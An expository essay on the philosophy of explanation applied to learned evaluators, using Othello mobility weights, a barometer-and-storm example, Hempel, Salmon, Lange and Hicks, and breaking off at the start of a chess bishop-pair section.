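# Why a learned feature predicts the outcome, and where the chain of why-questions can stop

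## Asking why a feature counts, and whether the questions must end

A learned evaluator is a function that takes a description of a situation and returns a score meant to track how well the situation will turn out. Learned evaluators can score chess positions, hospital patients and chatbots' draft replies. A fitting procedure, rather than a person, sets the scoring rule by adjusting the function until its scores match the known results of past cases about as well as they can. The outcome is the result the function has to predict, which may be a win, a death, a label or a person's preference. A feature is any property of the situation that the score depends on, whether or not people have a name for it.

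In the simplest kind of evaluator the score is a weighted sum:

s(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here x is the situation, f₁(x) is how much of the first feature it has, and w₁ is the weight on that feature. A neural network replaces the sum with something far more complicated, which makes even listing the features hard. But the question of why a feature counts already arises with the sum.

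One example comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them in a line. For *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995), Buro took about 60,000 games played by two programs, labelled the positions as won or lost mostly by how their games had ended, and fitted the weights by logistic regression. This method turns the score s into a probability of winning, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and looks for the weights that make the recorded results most probable. So s is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and one extra unit of a feature with weight w multiplies the odds of winning by eʷ. With invented weights of 0.7 on corners and 0.1 on available moves, a player who is one corner and five moves ahead has a score of 1.2 and a predicted winning chance of about 77 per cent. A second corner would roughly double the odds.

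Someone might ask why the 77 per cent is so high. It is high because the player is ahead in corners and in legal moves, and both carry positive weights. Legal moves count because in the recorded games the side with more mobility, as Othello players call a good supply of legal moves, won more often. The next question is why that side won more often. Many programmers would stop before asking it, and for their purposes they could. Buro describes the features of an evaluation function as measuring properties "correlated with the winning chance", and a program can play at world-class level with features chosen on that basis. If such a correlation is the only stated reason a feature counts, it is a statistically justified feature. But someone can always ask why the correlation holds, and then ask why again after each answer. This series of questions is the why-regress.

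### The weight and the game

"Why does mobility count?" combines two questions. The evaluator question is why this function gives the feature its weight, and the answer lies in the data and the fitting procedure. The world question is why the feature goes together with the outcome at all. That answer lies in Othello itself, where a player who runs short of moves must sooner or later make a bad one.

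A feature's usefulness in the game can differ from the weight a statistical method gives it, and Buro had to deal with this when choosing games for fitting the weights. Experts know which features matter and try to maximise them, so those features hardly vary in games between experts, and a method fitted to such games would give them small weights. Buro saw no way to get a reasonable weight for corners without games in which somebody fell into a trap and lost one. He therefore used early versions of the programs with little computing time, and openings that mostly led to lopsided positions. The weight on corners can rise or fall with the strength of the players in the database, even though a corner is equally useful whoever is playing, since no one can ever flip a disc there. A person who knew everything about the weight would therefore still need to learn how the game works.

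Physicists who use machine learning have had to make a similar distinction. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats the ease of computing or approximating a model as independent of the model's scientific content.

The word "correlates" also needs care. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) collect the different things people can mean when they call a feature irrelevant. A feature is irrelevant to the function if changing it alone never changes the score. It is marginally irrelevant to the outcome if knowing it by itself gives no information about the outcome, and conditionally irrelevant if it gives none to someone who already knows all the other features. It is irrelevant to prediction if the best achievable accuracy stays the same without it. It is causally irrelevant if intervening to set it to another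 value would not change the chances of the outcome.

If the same column of numbers appears in the data twice, each copy goes with the outcome as strongly as before, but neither adds anything to the other. In a weighted sum, one could shift weight between the copies without changing any score. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the second copy "matters" and both be right. According to Raskutti and colleagues, whether a feature goes with the outcome and whether it adds to the other features are different scientific questions, not rival estimates of one quantity.

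When a programmer says that mobility correlates with winning, the plain meaning is that wins are more common in the data where mobility is high, which is a marginal association. The evaluator question is about the function. The world question is very often about causes, and a marginal association can hold without a causal link.

### The moon's one face

Must the world question have an answer before "because it correlates" can explain anything? This question reflects a general worry about explanation that isn't specific to evaluators. If only what we already understand can explain something, and we can understand something only through an explanation of it, then a chain of why-questions either goes on forever or ends at something nobody understands. In both cases, the whole chain seems worthless.

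The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, thinks the worry rests on a mistake. He gives the example of the moon, which always shows the earth the same side because it takes exactly as long to turn once on its axis as to go once round the earth. This is news to most people, who suppose that the moon shows one face because it does not spin. One can then ask why the two periods are equal, which Lipton calls a different but excellent question. A person who cannot answer it has still learned why we see only one side.

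Alan Boss of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, replying in Scientific American, answers the further question. He says the moon's spin matches its orbit because of tidal locking, in which the forces that raise tides in the oceans also act on the moon's solid body. According to Matson in *"Man in the Moon" Facing Factors Figured*, the moon once spun faster, and the earth's pull slowed it until its spin and orbit matched. We can then ask why it locked with this side towards us, since the far side stands higher and might have seemed more likely to face the earth. We still keep the understanding each earlier answer gave us when we ask a new question.

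A regress like that is benign, because each answer explains something even when the next one is missing. In a vicious regress, no answer explains anything until all of them are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the vicious kind. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who has borrowed it from Craig, who has borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne now has sugar, yet nobody is a bag short. If the chain had a last lender, we could say where the sugar came from, but with an endless chain of borrowers it seems to have come from nowhere. Lipton claims, in effect, that understanding is not a substance, like sugar, that an explanation must have before it can pass it on.

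He turns this into a test. Any theory of what understanding consists in should allow an unexplained fact to explain something. He sets two further tests beside it. A theory should keep knowing that something is so apart from understanding why. And it should leave room for what philosophers call self-evidencing explanations, where the thing explained is itself a main part of our evidence for the explanation. (His dog Rex explains the shredded teddy bear on the floor, and the shredded bear is the only direct evidence against Rex.) Then he runs five conceptions of understanding through the tests, with these results, where "yes" means a pass:

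| To understand a fact is to… | Knowing that / understanding why | Why-regress | Self-evidencing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a good reason to believe it | no | no | no |
| find it familiar | yes | no | no |
| see it as part of a unified pattern | yes | maybe | yes |
| see that it had to happen | yes | no | yes |
| know something about its causes | yes | yes | yes |

The why-regress column is the one relevant to evaluators. Causation passes because we can know that one event caused another without knowing what caused the first. Unification may pass, because explaining a fact might just mean fitting it into a wider pattern, which we can do without fitting that pattern into a still wider one. The reason conception fails if every reason for believing something needs a further reason, because then nothing could explain until it had itself been explained. Familiarity has the same problem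 if only the familiar can explain and the familiar is what we already understand. Necessity fails if only what is itself necessary can make something else necessary.

The ifs in that paragraph are Lipton's. His table gives a flat "no", but he hedges the underlying arguments in the text, and a defender of the necessity conception in particular could try to deny the condition. (Lipton admits to some sympathy with that conception.) The moon is also a slightly awkward example for the causal conception, because its equal periods don't cause it to show us one face. Given the geometry, they more or less amount to its doing so. The causal explanation starts one step further back, with the tides. Lipton can accept this, since he grants that some explanations are not causal. For example, if many spinning sticks are thrown into the air, more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical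 at any instant, because a stick has more ways of being nearly horizontal. The moon example therefore gives good support to the claim that the regress is benign, but less to the claim that causation makes it so.

### Why it is so, and why believe it

The reason conception does worst in the table, failing every test. It is also the conception that people who work with statistics are most likely to slide into, because "Why P?" can be short for "Why should I believe that P?" Lipton gives the example of a trusted computer adviser who tells you that your hard disc is badly fragmented. You then have an excellent reason to believe that it is fragmented, but no idea why it is.

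A well-tested evaluator is in much the same position as the adviser. Suppose the link between mobility and winning holds up in ten thousand games not used in the fitting. A player who sees that she has high mobility then has good reason to believe she will probably win. If her opponent asks how she knows, she can cite the record, and that may be enough. If he asks why high mobility should lead to wins, the record confirms the link but doesn't explain it.

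Explanation and evidence can run in opposite directions. A galaxy's movement away from us explains why its light is shifted towards the red, and the red shift is essential evidence that the galaxy is moving away. Lipton does not consider this viciously circular, because explaining something is different from giving evidence for it.

Justification also has a regress, and it has worried philosophers much more. A belief that rests on an unjustified belief seems unjustified too. Foundationalists stop the chain at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, coherentists let beliefs support one another as a system, and infinitists accept that the reasons go on forever. Peter Klein, an infinitist whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suggests that one claim may count as a reason for another just because it makes the other sufficiently probable. A correlation does roughly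 this. In practice, the Othello player's chain of justification ends with the recorded games and the assumption that the next game will be like them. That is a large assumption and can turn out false. But it concerns how far to trust the prediction, and someone could remove every doubt about it without learning anything about how mobility wins games.

### The demand for a last answer

Some people object to ending a chain of explanations at an unexplained fact. The principle of sufficient reason holds that every fact has a sufficient reason why it is so. Leibniz named the principle, and many scholars also find it in Spinoza's earlier work. If it is true without restriction, there are no brute facts, meaning facts with no explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) distinguishes a factive version, which is a claim about the world that a single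 brute fact would refute, from a regulative version, which is a rule that inquirers should keep looking when a fact seems to have no explanation.

Émilie du Châtelet argued in 1740 that ordinary inference relies on the principle of sufficient reason. When we put two balls on a pair of scales and neither side drops, we conclude that they weigh the same. If things could happen for no reason, the scales might be level for no reason and the conclusion would not follow. Her argument also applies to fitted weights. Anyone who trusts a correlation to hold in the next game assumes that it will not lapse for no reason, and so seems to assume that something keeps it in place. This probably doesn't show that every fact has an explanation, since one could trust the scales without taking a view on everything else, but it is hard to fault as a reason to keep looking for explanations. The principle still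 has defenders. Della Rocca (2023), in *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, offers a new argument for the premise that critics had thought question-begging in Leibniz's proof.

The principle does not by itself settle where chains end. A defender of it who refuses brute facts has to accept either endless chains of explanation or facts that explain themselves, and both options are uncomfortable. Leibniz objected to endless chains with the example of a geometry book that has always existed, each copy made from an earlier one. On Billon's (2023) reading of the objection, in *A Recipe for Non-Wellfounded but Complete Chains of Explanations*, each copy is explained by the copy before it and a faithful scribe. But faithful scribes could equally well have been copying the Bible all along, so nothing in the chain explains why the books are geometry books. Billon does not conclude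 that every endless chain has this fault. On his account, a chain is complete, apart from the laws it relies on, if those laws explain the series as a whole and not only each member by way of the next.

Ricki Bliss, another philosopher in this debate, takes the more relaxed view that whether such a regress is vicious depends on what we wanted to explain. The regress explains why this copy is a geometry book, but not why there are any geometry books. Our Othello player's opponent is asking the more modest kind of question. He wants to know why mobility wins games, and a good answer need not explain why the world contains regularities for a fitting procedure to find.

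A chain of why-questions may also properly stop at a fact that is not brute. Shamik Dasgupta has proposed that some facts are "autonomous", meaning that they are not the sort of thing that has an explanation, just as definitions are not the sort of thing that has a proof. Facts about what it is to be a certain thing might be autonomous. If the chain ended at one of these, the original question would need no further answer. A correlation between mobility and winning is clearly not autonomous, because one can ask what explains it.

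Marc Lange's *Why do the Laws Explain Why?* makes what is probably the most serious objection to letting the why-questions stop easily. Coulomb's law gives the force between two charged bodies at rest. On Lange's view, it explains the force between every such pair because the force had to be what it is. But if the law itself did not have to hold, it makes the force inevitable only on the condition that the law holds. Any fact provides this kind of "conditional inevitability". Given that George Washington was the first President, all sorts of things are inevitable, but nobody thinks this gives that fact the explanatory power of a law. A premise has to be necessary itself to make what follows from it necessary. Lange thinks that explanation is just like justification in this respect, and that the regress ought to bother us in both.

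Lange grants that every explanation people actually give ends somewhere, and that you can answer "Why p?" with q without knowing why q. But he argues that the fact where we stop explaining must still have an explanation. A belief that I use to support another must already be justified, even if nobody has ever asked me to justify it. In the same way, the facts behind a law must already be necessary, even if nobody has said why. In Lange's own solution the regress never ends, and each fact is necessary in virtue of further necessary facts.

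Lange explains this necessity in terms of what would still have been true if things had been different. Roughly, the laws are a set of truths that would all have held under any supposition consistent with the whole set, and also under nested suppositions. Accidental truths fail this test. As far as anyone knows, every solid gold cube is smaller than a cubic mile, but there might have been a larger one if Bill Gates had wanted it. Lange's more telling example is a car. On a dry, flat road, pressing the pedal down a given distance produces a given acceleration. This rule is correct even for presses that nobody has made, but it would have failed if somebody had modified the engine. Lange thinks that a rule that could so easily have failed lacks the power to explain, and that the conditions that keep it true presumably belong in the explanation.

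A fitted weight is much more like the pedal than like Coulomb's law. Buro found that the best weights depended on how far the game had gone, and he grouped his positions by the number of discs on the board before fitting the weights.

Lipton can answer the objection from the principle of sufficient reason by agreeing that the moon's equal periods have a reason. He claims that the first explanation works even before anyone gives that reason, and someone who believes that everything has an explanation can accept this. Derek Parfit, whom Lange cites, thought that an explanation resting on a brute fact is still an explanation, but added that it might in the end be merely a better description. That worry is fair in the moon's case, because the answer comes close to describing the same motion again.

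To Lange, Lipton can reply that causes do not work by handing on necessity. One of his own examples is of eating a campfire meal with a stick because he had forgotten to pack a spoon. The forgetting explains the stick, and nothing about it was inevitable. So Lange's argument bites on explanations that claim to show that something had to happen, and it leaves the camper alone. Even among necessary truths there may be exceptions. The philosopher Bob Hale distinguished explanations that transmit necessity from explanations in which the premise happens to be necessary but its necessity does no work. I̶n̶ ̶b̶o̶t̶h̶ ̶

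cases, the camper's and Hale's, the premise has to be true, and the explanation does not draw on its having had to be true.

Lipton gives no rule for telling which unexplained facts can explain others. He admits that nobody has an adequate account of causation, and that many causes explain nothing in context. For example, a student can't explain a late essay by citing the Big Bang. The moon's periods can be left unexplained, but it doesn't follow that every fact can.

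Even if an explanation may rest on a premise nobody has explained, it is unclear whether a bare correlation can be that premise. The correlation between mobility and winning in the recorded games answers the evaluator question well, because it is what made the weight positive. It can't answer the world question, which asks why that correlation exists. The hard case is a single position. Suppose we say that this player will probably win because she has high mobility and mobility goes with winning. This has the form of an explanation with one unexplained premise, like the one about the moon. Whether it is an explanation may depend on whether explaining means deducing a fact from a law, describing the process or the parts that produce it, or finding the difference between this case and some other.

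## A falling barometer and a coming storm: a correlation used as a premise

"High mobility goes with winning, and she had high mobility, so she won" looks like a deduction from a general truth. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientific explanations are deductions of this kind. Philosophers call their account the deductive-nomological (DN) model, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists its conditions. The fact we want to explain must follow logically from the premises, the premises must be true, and at least one premise must be a law of nature without which the deduction would fail.

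Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* uses an example that the philosopher John Dewey noticed while washing up. Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles grew out from under the rims, stopped, and shrank back. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and pushed the soap film outwards. When the glass and air cooled, the film went back in. The premises of this explanation are particular facts (the temperatures, the soapy puddle on the plate) and laws about gases and heat. Hempel points out that without the gas laws, the warming of the air would merely be something that happened before the bubbles grew. He thinks we understand the bubbles because the facts and laws together show that they were "to be expected".

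A barometer doesn't quite fit this mould, because storms do not follow every fall. Hempel allows for such cases with a second form, inductive-statistical explanation. John Jones recovers from a streptococcus infection. He took penicillin, and the probability of recovery with penicillin is close to 1. These premises don't guarantee that Jones recovers, but they make it very likely. Here is the barometer in the same form:

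- The probability of a storm, given that the barometer has fallen, is r.
- The barometer fell this morning.
- So, with strength r: a storm came this afternoon.

The number r measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Another philosopher, C. I. Lewis, had used a barometer example to argue that we may conclude outright that tomorrow will probably be fair. Hempel objects that an event is probable only relative to some body of evidence, and that other evidence may make the same storm unlikely. He also requires r to be "fairly close to 1", but thinks it would be arbitrary to set a minimum such as 0.8, so it is unclear whether the Othello player's 77 per cent would be high enough for him.

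The barometer argument is good for prediction, and anyone deciding whether to take in the washing has good reason to use it. But the barometer's fall did not cause the storm, so breaking the barometer would not have prevented the rain.

Hempel discusses a close parallel. Small white spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, appear early in measles. If the later symptoms always follow, we can deduce from the spots that a child will have a fever, yet we would not say that the fever came because of the spots. Hempel suggests that our reluctance may come from doubting the law, since a little virus injected into the cheek might produce the spots without the illness. Similarly, a barometer in a sealed jar falls when the air is pumped out, and no storm follows. But this reply only helps with laws that have no exceptions. A statistical law allows for exceptions, and a few barometers in jars would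 hardly change r.

The problem also arises when the laws are not in doubt. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. We can also deduce the height from the shadow in the same way, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height. Hempel held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

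### A thousand days of weather

An invented example shows what is wrong with the barometer. Suppose that air pressure drops on 20 per cent of days. The barometer falls on 90 per cent of those days and, being a poor instrument, on 5 per cent of the others. Storms come on 70 per cent of the days when pressure drops and on 5 per cent of the others, whatever the barometer does. A thousand days then look like this:

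| | Storm | No storm | Share with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure dropped, barometer fell | 126 | 54 | 70% |
| Pressure dropped, barometer did not fall | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| No drop in pressure, barometer fell | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| No drop in pressure, barometer did not fall | 38 | 722 | 5% |

The barometer fell on 220 of the thousand days, and 128 of those had storms, so P(storm | barometer fell) is about 0.58, compared with 0.18 over all the days. This makes the barometer useful for predicting storms. But someone who already knows that pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, because the chance of a storm is then 0.70 whether the barometer fell or not. Pressure screens the barometer off from the storm. In general, C screens A off from B if P(B | A and C) = P(B | C), so that once we know C, A gives no further information about B. The barometer does not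 screen pressure off from the storm, because among the days when the barometer fell, the chance of a storm is 0.70 with a drop in pressure and 0.05 without one.

The fitted weights show the same thing. A logistic regression on these thousand days, with the barometer as its only feature, gives a falling barometer a weight of about 3.0, so a fall multiplies the odds of a storm by about 19. If we add a column for pressure, its weight is about 3.8 and the barometer's weight drops to exactly zero. But if nobody had recorded the pressure, the fitted function would not show that the barometer was standing in for something else.

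A higher probability would not make the barometer argument a better explanation, so the fact that 0.58 is not close to 1 is the wrong reason for Hempel to reject it. Suppose the barometer falls on only one in a thousand of the days without a drop in air pressure, and storms follow 99 per cent of pressure drops. P(storm | barometer fell) is then about 0.99, but the barometer's fall explains the storm no better than before.

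A more relevant rule of Hempel's requires that the probability in the argument still be right for any narrower class that we know the case belongs to. The rule is needed because the same patient can belong to one class in which recovery is nearly certain and another in which it is very unlikely, as Jones would if his infection resisted penicillin. A meteorologist who knows that pressure has dropped can't use the figure of 0.58, because the figure when pressure has dropped is 0.70.

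A sailor who has only the good barometer knows of no narrower class, so his argument satisfies the rule. Hempel accepts that statistical explanation is relative to what people know at the time. But then the barometer would explain the storm for the sailor but not for the meteorologist, which is hard to believe. The rule also allows useless premises. "Pressure dropped and the barometer fell" gives the right probability for the narrowest class, so the barometer counts as part of the explanation even though it adds nothing to it.

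### Salmon's partition

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, wanted to keep such premises out of explanations. His best-known example is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the result follows validly from true premises, but the deduction does not explain it. Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". In his 1971 statistical-relevance model, an explanation is therefore no longer treated as an argument.

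On this model, C is relevant to B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). To explain why a member of A has the property B, we have to give:

- the probability of B in A as a whole;
- a division of A into cells, with the probability of B in each, such that different cells have different probabilities and no further relevant division of any cell is possible;
- the cell to which this member belongs.

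The probability of a storm over all days is 0.18. If nothing else in the example matters, the cells are the days when pressure dropped, with a storm probability of 0.70, and the days when it did not, with a probability of 0.05. Today belongs to the first cell. The barometer is not in the list because splitting either cell by whether the barometer fell leaves the probability unchanged. The barometer can't be used to define the cells either. The probability is 0.58 on days when it fell and about 0.07 on days when it did not, but splitting either group by pressure changes the probability again.

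Salmon also drops the demand for high probability. Forty of the thousand days had a storm without any drop in pressure, against odds of nineteen to one. His list explains those storms too, and it would equally have explained a calm day. Hempel would have resisted this. Michael Scriven, one of his critics, pointed out that only people with syphilis develop the disease paresis, though most of them never do. He thought that earlier syphilis could therefore explain a case of paresis that nobody could have predicted. Hempel replied that buying a ticket would then explain a man's win in the Irish sweepstakes.

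When an evaluator gives a player a 23 per cent chance and she wins, Hempel would say her score does not explain the win. Salmon's answer would depend on whether the score's features leave out anything relevant, and in Othello they surely do. His best case for treating likely and unlikely results alike is radioactive decay, where by most accounts no further fact separates the atom that decays from the one that does not. Othello has no dice, and more detail about the position and the players keeps changing the probability, so a handful of features falls far short of what Salmon requires, which is cells that no further relevant fact can divide.

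Even a perfect set of cells would not show which factor causes which. Suppose the falling barometer made the pressure drop, and the pressure drop brought the storm. With suitable probabilities, this chain would produce the same thousand days, and pressure would still screen off the barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that a common cause and a chain of causes can have the same pattern of statistical relevance. To tell them apart here, someone would have to interfere with the barometer and see whether the weather changed. Salmon later gave up on explaining explanation through statistics alone and turned to causal processes.

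### Laws from wider laws

A DN theorist explains why a law holds by giving another deduction. Freely falling bodies obey Galileo's law because it very nearly follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. Strictly, Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law, since it implies that a body's acceleration grows slightly as it falls. Hempel counts this in favour of the explanation. Newton's theory explains why Galileo's law passed its tests, which all involved short falls, and it also applies to comets, tides and double stars.

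For the barometer, the next question is why its falls go together with storms at all. We can deduce that correlation from the other figures in the example:

P(storm | barometer fell) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.128 / 0.22 ≈ 0.58

Hempel calls deducing one statistical regularity from wider ones deductive-statistical explanation. So a correlation that fails to explain any particular storm can have a good explanation of its own. One can then ask why the barometer falls when pressure does. In the seventeenth century, Evangelista Torricelli proposed that we live under a sea of air, whose weight holds up the mercury in the tube. If he was right, the column should be shorter higher up, where there is less air above it. Pascal's brother-in-law carried a barometer up a mountain, the Puy-de-Dôme, and found that the column did get shorter.

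The series ends at laws that do not follow from any others. The DN conditions allow this because they require the premises to be true but not to have been explained. A law can therefore explain what falls under it before anyone has derived it from a wider law, so the regress of why-questions is harmless on this account.

The DN model may even make it too easy to stop asking why. Suppose a piece of ice floating in a glass of water melts and the water level stays the same. Hempel explains this from Archimedes' principle. Floating ice weighs as much as the water it displaces, so it melts into just enough water to fill that space. But the laws used in this explanation also imply a much narrower one, that the level never changes when floating ice melts in a glass of water. With that law as the premise, "the level stayed the same because it always does" meets every DN condition. Hempel allows that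 we could use such a law to explain the event, and adds only that science also aims at broader ones.

Hempel takes a similar example from Galileo, in which gunners knew from experience that a cannon fires furthest at 45 degrees. One of Galileo's characters remarks that understanding why is worth far more than learning the fact from gunners or from repeated trials. Galileo also derived that shots at equal angles above and below 45 degrees carry equally far, which the gunners may never have noticed. A fitted evaluator contains the same kind of knowledge the gunners had. Whether this knowledge can serve as even a narrow law depends on what a law is.

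### Could a weight be a law?

Even if it is true that every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald, that generalisation can't explain why Harry Smith, who sits on the board, is bald. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure can explain why the oxygen in a particular cylinder expanded. Hempel, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, notes that the gas law also supports claims about what would have happened, such as that some unheated oxygen would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure. The generalisation about the board doesn't support the claim that Robert Crocker would have been bald if he had joined.

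Other ways of marking the difference work less well. A law need not have many instances, since a law about double stars with exactly equal masses might have only one, or none. A generalisation that mentions a particular thing can also be a law, as Galileo's law mentions the earth. Hempel does not give a full definition and calls the problem "highly recalcitrant".

If we read a fitted weight as a statement about the games in the database, it is what Hempel calls a "telescoped" summary of a finite set of data, and he denies that such summaries are laws. A long series of tests showing that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature gives us good reason to expect the same of the next piece of metal, but the test results don't explain why its resistance rises when it does.

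We could also read the weight as a claim about every game of Othello, including games that nobody will play. It would then have the general form of a law, but we would still need to ask whether it supports claims about what would have happened. Some probabilities do support such claims. A regular tetrahedron with numbered faces has a one in four chance of landing on any given face, and Hempel says that this could be true even if the tetrahedron were destroyed before anyone threw it. That chance comes from the tetrahedron's shape, whereas the weight on corners can shift with the strength of the players.

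The barometer has the same weakness. In a place where pressure drops on only 5 per cent of days, but storms follow those drops as often as before, P(storm | barometer fell) is about 0.37 instead of 0.58. The barometer's weight, when it is the only feature, falls from 3.0 to about 2.3, while the weight on pressure stays at 3.8. So fitted weights as a class are neither accidental nor lawlike. The barometer's weight changes because it depends partly on the climate where the data was collected.

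Biology, psychology and economics contain many generalisations that hold only within limits. Mendel's law of segregation gives each of the two versions of a gene an even chance of ending up in a sperm or egg cell, but some genes violate it through meiotic drive. Economists assume that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but people sometimes don't. James Woodward thinks that such generalisations meet too few of the usual criteria to count as laws but can still explain. If he is right, explanations don't always need laws, as the DN model requires. Sandra Mitchell uses different criteria and does count Mendel's generalisation as a law, which is consistent with the DN requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is hard to decide between them without a better account of laws.

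For a learned evaluator, whether we call a generalisation a law matters less than how far the players, the openings or the climate can change before the weight stops predicting well. Woodward's view suits this better, because he asks whether the generalisation stays true when conditions change. The weight on the barometer does poorly on either view.

### One flame and all flames

Even if some weight holds widely enough to count as a law, there is an objection to using it to explain particular cases. The objection applies to Humean views, named after David Hume, on which a law is nothing more than a regularity. In David Lewis's version, the laws are the regularities in the best system of truths about the world, the one that covers as much as possible while staying simple. (People who fit evaluators often make a similar trade between accuracy and simplicity.) If the law that flames containing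 sodium salt burn yellow is a summary of all such flames, then it seems circular to cite it to explain why one of them burns yellow.

Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, reviews the history of this dispute. Fred Dretske held that calling a universal truth explanatory is like calling a chair "a breath of air used to seat people". He thought that putting a case under a generalisation explains it no better than deducing Q from "P and Q" explains Q. Lange thinks this begs the question, because a Humean law is a regularity with a further property, its place in the best system, and that property might make it explanatory. He prefers Tim Maudlin's objection that, on the Humean view, the particular facts make the laws what they are, so the laws can't explain those facts.

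The worry is that, according to Maudlin, the yellow flame is part of what makes the law a law. It would not be a problem if the flame were only evidence for the law, since Lipton's shredded bear was also evidence for the dog that explained it.

Barry Loewer replied in 2012 that Maudlin had conflated two kinds of explanation. The flames explain the law metaphysically, because they are what make it a law, while the law explains each flame scientifically. This is circular only if both explanations are of the same kind. For a fitted weight, the two explanations are easy to distinguish. The recorded games explain why the weight has its value, which answers the evaluator question, and the pattern across games would have to explain why a particular player won. Having both is not circular, but Loewer's reply only removes an objection and gives no positive reason to think that the pattern explains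 the win.

Lange first replied, in 2013, that the two kinds of explanation are linked. If D is part of what makes E the case, and E scientifically explains F, then D helps to explain F scientifically. If D and F are both the same flame's burning yellow, then the flame's burning yellow helps to explain itself. Humeans such as Harjit Bhogal and Callum Duguid reject this linking principle. They think a scientific explanation works by fitting a case into a wide pattern, and that breaking the pattern back up into single flames removes what made it explanatory.

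So in 2023 Lange gave a circularity argument that doesn't need the principle. The flame helps to make the regularity a law, and being a law gives the regularity its power to explain, so the flame helps to give the law its power to explain that very flame. Both steps are now metaphysical. A Humean can answer that this circle is harmless, because the flame does not depend on the law that explains it. Lange thinks this answer leaves nothing recognisable as explanation. Duguid offers the example of someone who sits at the back of the lecture theatre because all the cool kids sit there. Lange replies that this may only point towards the explanation, which is whatever reason the cool kids have for sitting there. "She won because players with high mobility win" may well do the same.

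Lange's circle has a concrete form in an evaluator. Each game in Buro's collection helped to set the weight on mobility, if only slightly, and so helped to give the weight whatever power it has to explain that game's result. A later game had no part in the fitting, so using the weight to explain its result isn't circular if the weight is only a summary of old games. But such a summary explains a new game no better than old measurements explain the next piece of metal. If we instead read the weight as a regularity running through all games, it may qualify as a law. On the Humean view, however, the new game is then one of the instances that make the regularity a law, so the explanation is circular again.

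Hicks (2020), in *Breaking the explanatory circle*, avoids the original circle by denying that laws explain events. Suppose a beer is bitter because the brewer used a lot of hops. Many philosophers would say that the full explanation must include the law that all heavily hopped beers are bitter. Hicks thinks that the hops explain the bitterness by themselves, and that the law explains why they do. He compares laws to rules of inference, which take us from premises to a conclusion without being premises themselves. Since no law explains the bitterness, the bitterness can't explain itself by way of a law.

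Lange had already asked whether the circle comes back one level up, with the bitter beer helping to explain why hops can explain its bitterness. Hicks answers that we need to explain why the hops explain the bitterness rather than fail to. The beer is bitter either way, so its bitterness doesn't make the difference. The connection between hops and bitterness does, because it is a law rather than an accident. Lange responded in 2023 that, for a Humean, each instance also helps make a regularity a law and not merely true, because a regularity that covers more cases has a stronger claim to a place in the best system. He admits that one flame or one beer will seldom decide whether a regularity is a law. Since Hicks ties explanation to what makes a difference, he has some reason to say that so small a contribution explains nothing.

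On this view, the weight is not part of why the player won. If the connection is lawful, she won because she had more moves to choose from, and the regularity explains why having more moves could lead to a win. Hicks requires an event to follow from its explanation by way of a law, but he treats this as only one condition and leaves the others to whichever theory of explanation is right. His view therefore needs an added condition about causes to exclude the barometer as an explanation of the storm. He mentions that others, including Scriven, seem to give laws a lesser role, as evidence that one event explains another. That role suits a fitted weight rather well, since the record of past games is evidence of this kind.

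Hicks also has an unusual account of where why-questions stop. The law of gravitation, used as a rule of inference, lets us derive from no premises that massive bodies attract one another. Hicks calls such a fact "null explained". He is not sure whether this is really a kind of explanation, but he distinguishes null explained facts from accidents, which have no explanation of any kind. Very few regularities can be derived this way. To explain why all ravens are black, biologists need biochemical laws and also the fact that normal ravens share a certain physiology. Deriving the barometer's link with storms also takes more than laws, because the link depends on how often pressure drops where the barometer hangs.

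## The bishop pair in chess

The barometer seemed to explain storms only as long as nobody recorded the air pressure. A chess position has no hidden variable like this, because both players can see every piece and know the rules, so a correlation in chess should be easier to explain. Players have long believed that keeping both bishops is an advantage. In March 1999, the chess master Larry Kaufman published an article in *Chess Life* in which he measured the size of this advantage and then asked why it exists.

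A chessboard has 64 squares, alternately light and dark, and players name each square by its column (a to h) and its row (1 to 8). Each player starts with eight pawns, two knights, two bishops, two rooks, a queen and a king. A bishop slides any distance along a diagonal until it meets another piece or the edge. All the squares on a diagonal have the same colour, so a bishop never leaves the colour it started on. Each player starts with one bishop on a light square and one on a dark square. A knight moves two squares along a row or column and one square to the side, jumping over anything in its way, and always lands on a square of the opposite colour.

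Beginners learn a table of values in which a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. By that table, two bishops are worth the same as a bishop and a knight. Kaufman wanted to know the weight of the bishop pair as a separate feature, equal to 1 for a player who has both bishops and 0 otherwise.

### Half a pawn

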